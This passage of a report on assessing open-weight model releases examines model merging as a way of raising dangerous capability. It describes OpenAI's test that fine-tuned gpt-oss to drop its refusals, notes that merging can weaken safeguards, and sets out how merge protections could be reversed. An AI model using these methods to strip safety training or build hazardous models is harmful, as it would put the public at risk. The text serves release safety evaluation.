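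Damaged models can also look more dangerous than they are. When Hossain and colleagues searched only for the most harmful answers, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 59% to 18%. They therefore accepted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on that test. This rule suits a merge search less well, because a merge can lose general knowledge while gaining the skill being tested. A large drop is a reason to inspect the merge's answers, but not to discard it automatically.

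A merge may also seem broken because the tester has used the wrong chat template. A template is the arrangement of markers that separates the user's words from the model's, and developers train each chat model with a particular one. If the parents use different templates, the merged model may respond well to only one of them. Typical signs of the wrong template are that the model continues the user's question, writes both sides of the conversation or never stops. The tester can try each parent's template, as well as plain text, on a few practice questions. Hitit and colleagues used no template for any model, which treats all the models alike but may understate the abilities of those trained for chat.

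Mismatched vocabularies can cause a similar problem. If a partner model's developer added new tokens, the same token ID may stand for different tokens in the two models. The tester should match tokens by their text before merging the weights that represent them.

Another danger is that the partner model was trained on the test questions. It may have memorised the answers and could pass some of them on to the merged model, which would lead the tester to mistake memorised answers for skill. Model cards often don't list the training data, and many models have no card.

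If a partner scores 80% on a public test but 60% on new questions of the same difficulty, the gap suggests memorisation. So does a sharp fall in its score when the tester changes the numbers in a problem or reorders the possible answers. The safest questions are private ones written after the partner's files were last changed. The creation date on Hugging Face doesn't show when that was, because a developer can upload new weights later. Laufer and colleagues also note that the site lists 2 March 2022 as the creation date for every model created before then.

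### Storing and deleting merged models

If a merged model might be hazardous, the tester should treat it as hazardous until the results show otherwise. The tester should make and run it on an encrypted machine with no internet connection, limit who can use it, and log access. All the partner models should be downloaded beforehand, and any feature that uploads results to a public site should be turned off. Some older file formats can run hidden code when opened, so formats that contain only weights are safer.

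Most merged models have no further use after screening. At 16 bits per weight, 225 merges of a 7-billion-parameter model would fill about 3 terabytes. The tester can delete each one after scoring it and rebuild it later if necessary. Only the finalists need to remain until the release decision and any outside review are complete. Deletion should also cover backups, temporary files and compressed copies. If the disk was encrypted from the start, destroying every copy of the key makes any leftover data unreadable.

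The names of the partner models, the merge method and the coefficients fit on a few lines, and anyone who has them can rebuild the merged model from public files if the model under test is also public. Deleting the weights of a hazardous merge therefore may not remove the danger, and these settings need as much protection as the weights. A public report can describe the type of partner and the size of the gain without identifying the models, while authorised reviewers see the full record.

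## Using the result in a release decision

After the search, the developer has to decide whether to publish the weights, weighing the merge result alongside other results. The most complete public precedent is OpenAI's August 2025 test of gpt-oss, which modified the model by fine-tuning rather than merging.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b in the ways they thought a capable attacker would. They assumed the attacker had at least a million dollars to spend on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

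They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0%. They then trained it on specialist biology questions, for which it had a web browser, and on 264 capture-the-flag cyber security challenges, for which it had a computer terminal.

The comparison models in biology were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. In cyber security, the only comparison model was o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model significantly amplifies existing routes to severe harm, so a modified gpt-oss that scored below o3 was probably below that level too.

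On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but some of its leads were within the margin of error. On further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Cyber training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints.

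Much of the improvement in biology came from the fine-tuned model no longer refusing. On one test of written answers, the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model outscored human experts. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss had never refused, and fine-tuning made little difference. Most of its failures there were general, such as managing time badly or misusing tools, and testers can study these with harmless tasks.

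Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, so the comparison overstates the lead it would have over other open models given the same training. But their estimate of the worst case is too low, because their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and they didn't try combining gpt-oss with other language models. They list "ensembling with other LLMs" as a possible improvement but never mention merging weights in the main text. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss itself, so before release it would have had to make any model compatible enough to merge with gpt-oss.

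### Tests of later releases

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a comparable but apparently narrower test. The company fine-tuned Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, which corresponds to OpenAI's first step, and then ran them on its tests of hazardous knowledge and cyber skills. Neither gave more help than existing open models. The company doesn't describe training the models to be better at hazardous tasks, so its result is closer to a score for an unmitigated model than to a worst case. It also doesn't mention merging.

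There is less public detail about Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model from December 2026. According to Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model*, Amazon assessed it for harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy. Amazon may also have run a fine-tuning test, but that summary doesn't mention one.

Guidance has begun to include merging. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese company Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, lists merging among the changes that a worst-case analysis has to cover. But this appears in a discussion of whether safeguards survive modification, so a developer could follow the advice by checking whether a merge removes refusals, without checking whether it adds ability.

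### Comparing the scores with a threshold

Suppose a developer has decided not to publish a model's weights if any modified version could score 70% or more on a dangerous-capability test. The test has 400 questions, and the tester chose the merge using a separate set of questions to avoid selection error. The scores in this example are invented.

| Version | Score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 58% | about 63% |
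| Best merge | 63% | about 68% |
| Fine-tuned | 66% | about 71% |

The upper bound is the top of a 95% confidence interval. For a score p on n questions, it is roughly

p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which for the fine-tuned model gives 0.66 + 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 400) ≈ 0.71.

The decision in this case depends on the fine-tuned model's result. Its score is below the threshold but its upper bound isn't, so the developer can't rule out a true accuracy of 70% or more. The merged model would have passed on its own, so a developer that had run only a merge search might have published the weights without knowing that ordinary training raises accuracy more than merging does.

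The decision should depend on the most capable version that someone could plausibly make and share, even if many more people could make the merge. As the framework points out, people with few resources don't have to make difficult modifications themselves. A professional team can do the work once and publish the result for anyone to download.

The merge could still change the decision if it adds to what fine-tuning achieves. To check, the tester merges the fine-tuned model with the partner and runs the test again. If the merged model scores 66%, merging has added nothing. If it scores 72%, it is over the threshold even without an allowance for sampling error. If it scores 61%, this particular merge has made the model worse, and the tester still uses the fine-tuned model's 66%.

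With an upper bound of 71%, the developer could withhold the weights, give access in stages or measure more precisely. If the score stayed at 66%, testing with about 540 questions would lower the upper bound to 70%, and 1,600 would lower it to about 68%. The developer should set the number of questions before the new test. If it keeps adding questions until the bound falls below the threshold, it will sometimes pass a model by luck.

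Adding more questions to the test doesn't remove all the uncertainty, because the interval accounts only for chance in the selection of questions. An attacker could still exceed the upper bound with better training data, better tools or a merge partner that nobody tried.

### What the release would add

A developer can also ask how much the release would change what people are already able to do. On a given test, this is

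marginal gain = best score possible with the new weights − best score possible without them.

Both scores should include modified versions. If the partner in the example scores 63% on its own, the merge adds nothing to what the partner's owner already had. The fine-tuned model, at 66%, might still add something. If the best existing open model scores 57% as released and 65% after the same fine-tuning, the marginal gain is 1 point (66 − 65), but a tester who left the existing model unmodified would calculate a gain of 9 points.

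OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied heavily on this kind of comparison. For an open-weight release, other open models are usually the fairest baseline, because the controls on a closed model make it less useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues accounted for these controls by using o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.

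Open models are now only months behind closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, according to a calculation by the engineer Sebastian Raschka in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out. In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, put the gap at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

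The size of the gap between open and frontier models depends on the test. The estimate of 4 to 7 months for cyber skills comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities, so it may have slightly underestimated them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private ones but 4 to 6 months on public ones. A developer that relies on public benchmarks may therefore overrate existing open models and underestimate how much its own release adds.

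The best open model also isn't the right baseline for everyone, because most people can't run it. Tom's Hardware reports that the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's set-up for running it lists at least 64 AI chips. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top open model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A small new model could therefore give people with modest equipment abilities they didn't have before, even if a much larger open model outscores it. Merging makes this more likely, since it can add skill without adding size. Thinking Machines raised a related question when it asked whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, as well as whether it would extend them.

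A model can be unsafe even if its marginal gain is small. Suppose the best open model scores 58% and each new release adds 3 points. Each developer can say its model adds little, but the fourth release scores 70%. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk. The developer should keep the fixed threshold even when the comparison with other models is reassuring.

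### Safety margins and retesting

A merge result starts to go out of date as soon as the weights are public, because other people can then make new models to merge with the released one. Sometimes the developer makes them too. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers two models that the company fine-tuned from gpt-oss to check content against written policies. These models are harmless, but they share a base with gpt-oss and didn't exist when Wallace and colleagues tested it.

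One answer is to leave a safety margin below the threshold. The framework contains an argument for lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, but doesn't specify the difference. A developer could estimate it from merges of an older model that were published after its release. If the best of those merges scored 4 points higher than the best modified version tested before release, the developer would lower the 70% threshold to a working limit of 66%. In the example, the merge's upper bound of 68% would then also exceed the limit.

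If the baseline for that comparison were the older model as released, the 4-point gain would include improvements that a pre-release search would have found, and the margin would count them twice. Even with the right baseline, the margin is a rough estimate because it is based on only one older model. It is still the only one of the two answers that could lead the developer to stop a release.

The other answer is to retest when a notable merge partner appears. The framework recommends retesting after a material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use, agent abilities or the form of release. These are mainly changes that a developer makes to its own model. A new partner can raise the risk without any change to the released model, so retesting needs a separate trigger for new partners.

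That trigger has to be selective, since a popular model may have thousands of descendants. A developer might retest when a new model meets two conditions:

- It shares the released model's base, or someone has shown a working way to transfer its skills.
- It beats the released model by at least 10 points on a harmless ability that the threat scenario requires.

The developer can save its harmless test questions and run them on each candidate partner. A partner needs a hazardous test only if it passes this check and its merges also improve on those questions. The 10-point figure is arbitrary and should be lower for a model that barely passed its release test.

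Retesting uses a real merge partner, whereas the margin was based on a guess about one, but the results come too late to prevent the release. The developer can still respond to them by warning the authorities, asking hosting sites to remove a dangerous merge, or holding back a larger model from the same family. The results also show whether the original margin was large enough, which helps the developer set the next one.

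The developer of a new partner model may be in a better position to act, because it can test the model in merges with existing open models that share its base before publishing it, and can still withhold it. A company that releases a base model first and specialist versions later should test each specialist version this way before release, because it controls when these compatible partners come out.

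The developer has to keep watching after release to notice new partners. The EU's Code of Practice includes a measure on post-market monitoring, which requires companies that sign the Code to gather information on whether a model's risks are still acceptable. Suggested methods include watching software repositories, public forums and social media. For an open-weight model, that could mean regularly searching sites such as Hugging Face for new descendants. If there is good reason to think the original safety case no longer holds, the developer has to reassess the risk and update its report to the EU's AI Office.

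This monitoring can't detect merges that people make and keep on their own machines, so finding no dangerous merge in public is weak evidence that none exists. The framework suggests looking for indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on similar models that companies host themselves.

Public merges can also be hard to judge from ordinary use. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that merging can weaken a model's protections without affecting its performance on tasks, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The two companies advise users to check a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file is the one its publisher released. An investigator can use a signature to check whether someone has altered a tested model, but not to learn what the altered version can do.

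### What to report

The report should let readers judge the decision without helping them rebuild a dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues published their scores and a general account of the training, but not the modified weights. They judged that the account would give attackers little help. Reporting a merge needs more care, because a few model names and settings may be enough to recreate it.

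| Subject | Public report | Authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Results for the released, unmitigated, partner, fine-tuned and merged models, with intervals and compliance rates | Results for each hazardous question |
| Search | Number of partners and merges, computing budget, stopping rule and the date when the partner list closed | Partner names, versions, merging method and coefficients |
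| Test | Number and type of questions, and whether the search had used them | The hazardous questions and the models' answers |
| Decision | Threshold, safety margin, retesting triggers and the reason for leaving anything out | Sensitive details of the threat scenario |
| Weights | Whether the tester has deleted the merged models | Supervised access to any that remain |

Even the type of partner model can reveal too much. If only two public models share the base model and specialise in a certain skill, naming the skill nearly identifies the partner. The public report can instead refer only to "a specialist model" and give the size of the gain. Outside reviewers who have seen the full record can confirm that the score is accurate.

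The report should also include any search that found no gain, with the size of the search, and any decision not to test merging. Neither the main text of OpenAI's study nor Thinking Machines' account mentions merging, so readers can't tell whether the developers considered it and saw no need or whether they never thought of it.

### Weights that resist merging

Some researchers are trying to publish models that work normally on their own but fail when merged. *Model Unmerging* (2025) contrasts this kind of protection with detection, in which the owner plants a recognisable response that survives a merge and helps them prove that someone used the model.

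One form of protection rewrites the weights without changing what the model does. The attention part of a transformer multiplies a query matrix W_Q by the transpose of a key matrix W_K. For any invertible matrix A,

(W_Q A)(A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

so the developer can alter both matrices and leave their product as it was. With single numbers, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 have a product of 6. Changing them to 20 and 0.3 still gives 6. But averaging the altered pair with the original gives 11 and 1.65, whose product is about 18. The merge fails even though the two models were identical in behaviour.

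*Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) describes two methods of this kind, PaRaMS and Merge-Lock. Both must rewrite all the weights, so they can't protect an adapter published on its own. The paper's own method adds the resistance during fine-tuning, which also works for adapters. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method, MergeGuard, cut the accuracy of merged models by up to 90% while the protected model lost less than 1.5%.

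The case for using methods that protect a model against merging is that they lower its performance only slightly and could stop people who rely on standard merging software. Even with a modest obstacle, fewer people could merge the model. Protection could also keep a new specialist model from being easily merged with older ones.

But Chen and colleagues designed MergeGuard to stop free-riders from using a developer's work without permission, and an attacker who wants a dangerous ability may try much harder. If the original base is public, comparing it with the protected model may reveal how the developer rewrote the weights. In the example, dividing 20 by 2 gives the factor of 10, which the attacker can reverse. Fine-tuning normally changes weights so little that a similar estimate could work on full matrices. Resistance built in during training may be harder to undo, but the attacker could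 still fine-tune the protected model or train it on a partner's answers.

Rewriting the weights also doesn't stop people from making merge partners by fine-tuning the protected model. Suppose two people fine-tune the altered pair (20, 0.3) and get (20.2, 0.3) and (20, 0.31). The average is (20.1, 0.305), with a product of about 6.1, so the merge works. If the developer trained the model from scratch, these fine-tuned versions are the main source of future partners.

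Protecting models against merging would also hinder legitimate users. Merging is a cheap way for small groups to adapt open models, for example to their own languages, and outside evaluators couldn't easily check what a protected model might become. A developer that uses such protection should run its merge search on the unprotected weights, and shouldn't reduce its safety margin unless the protection has withstood deliberate attempts to remove it.
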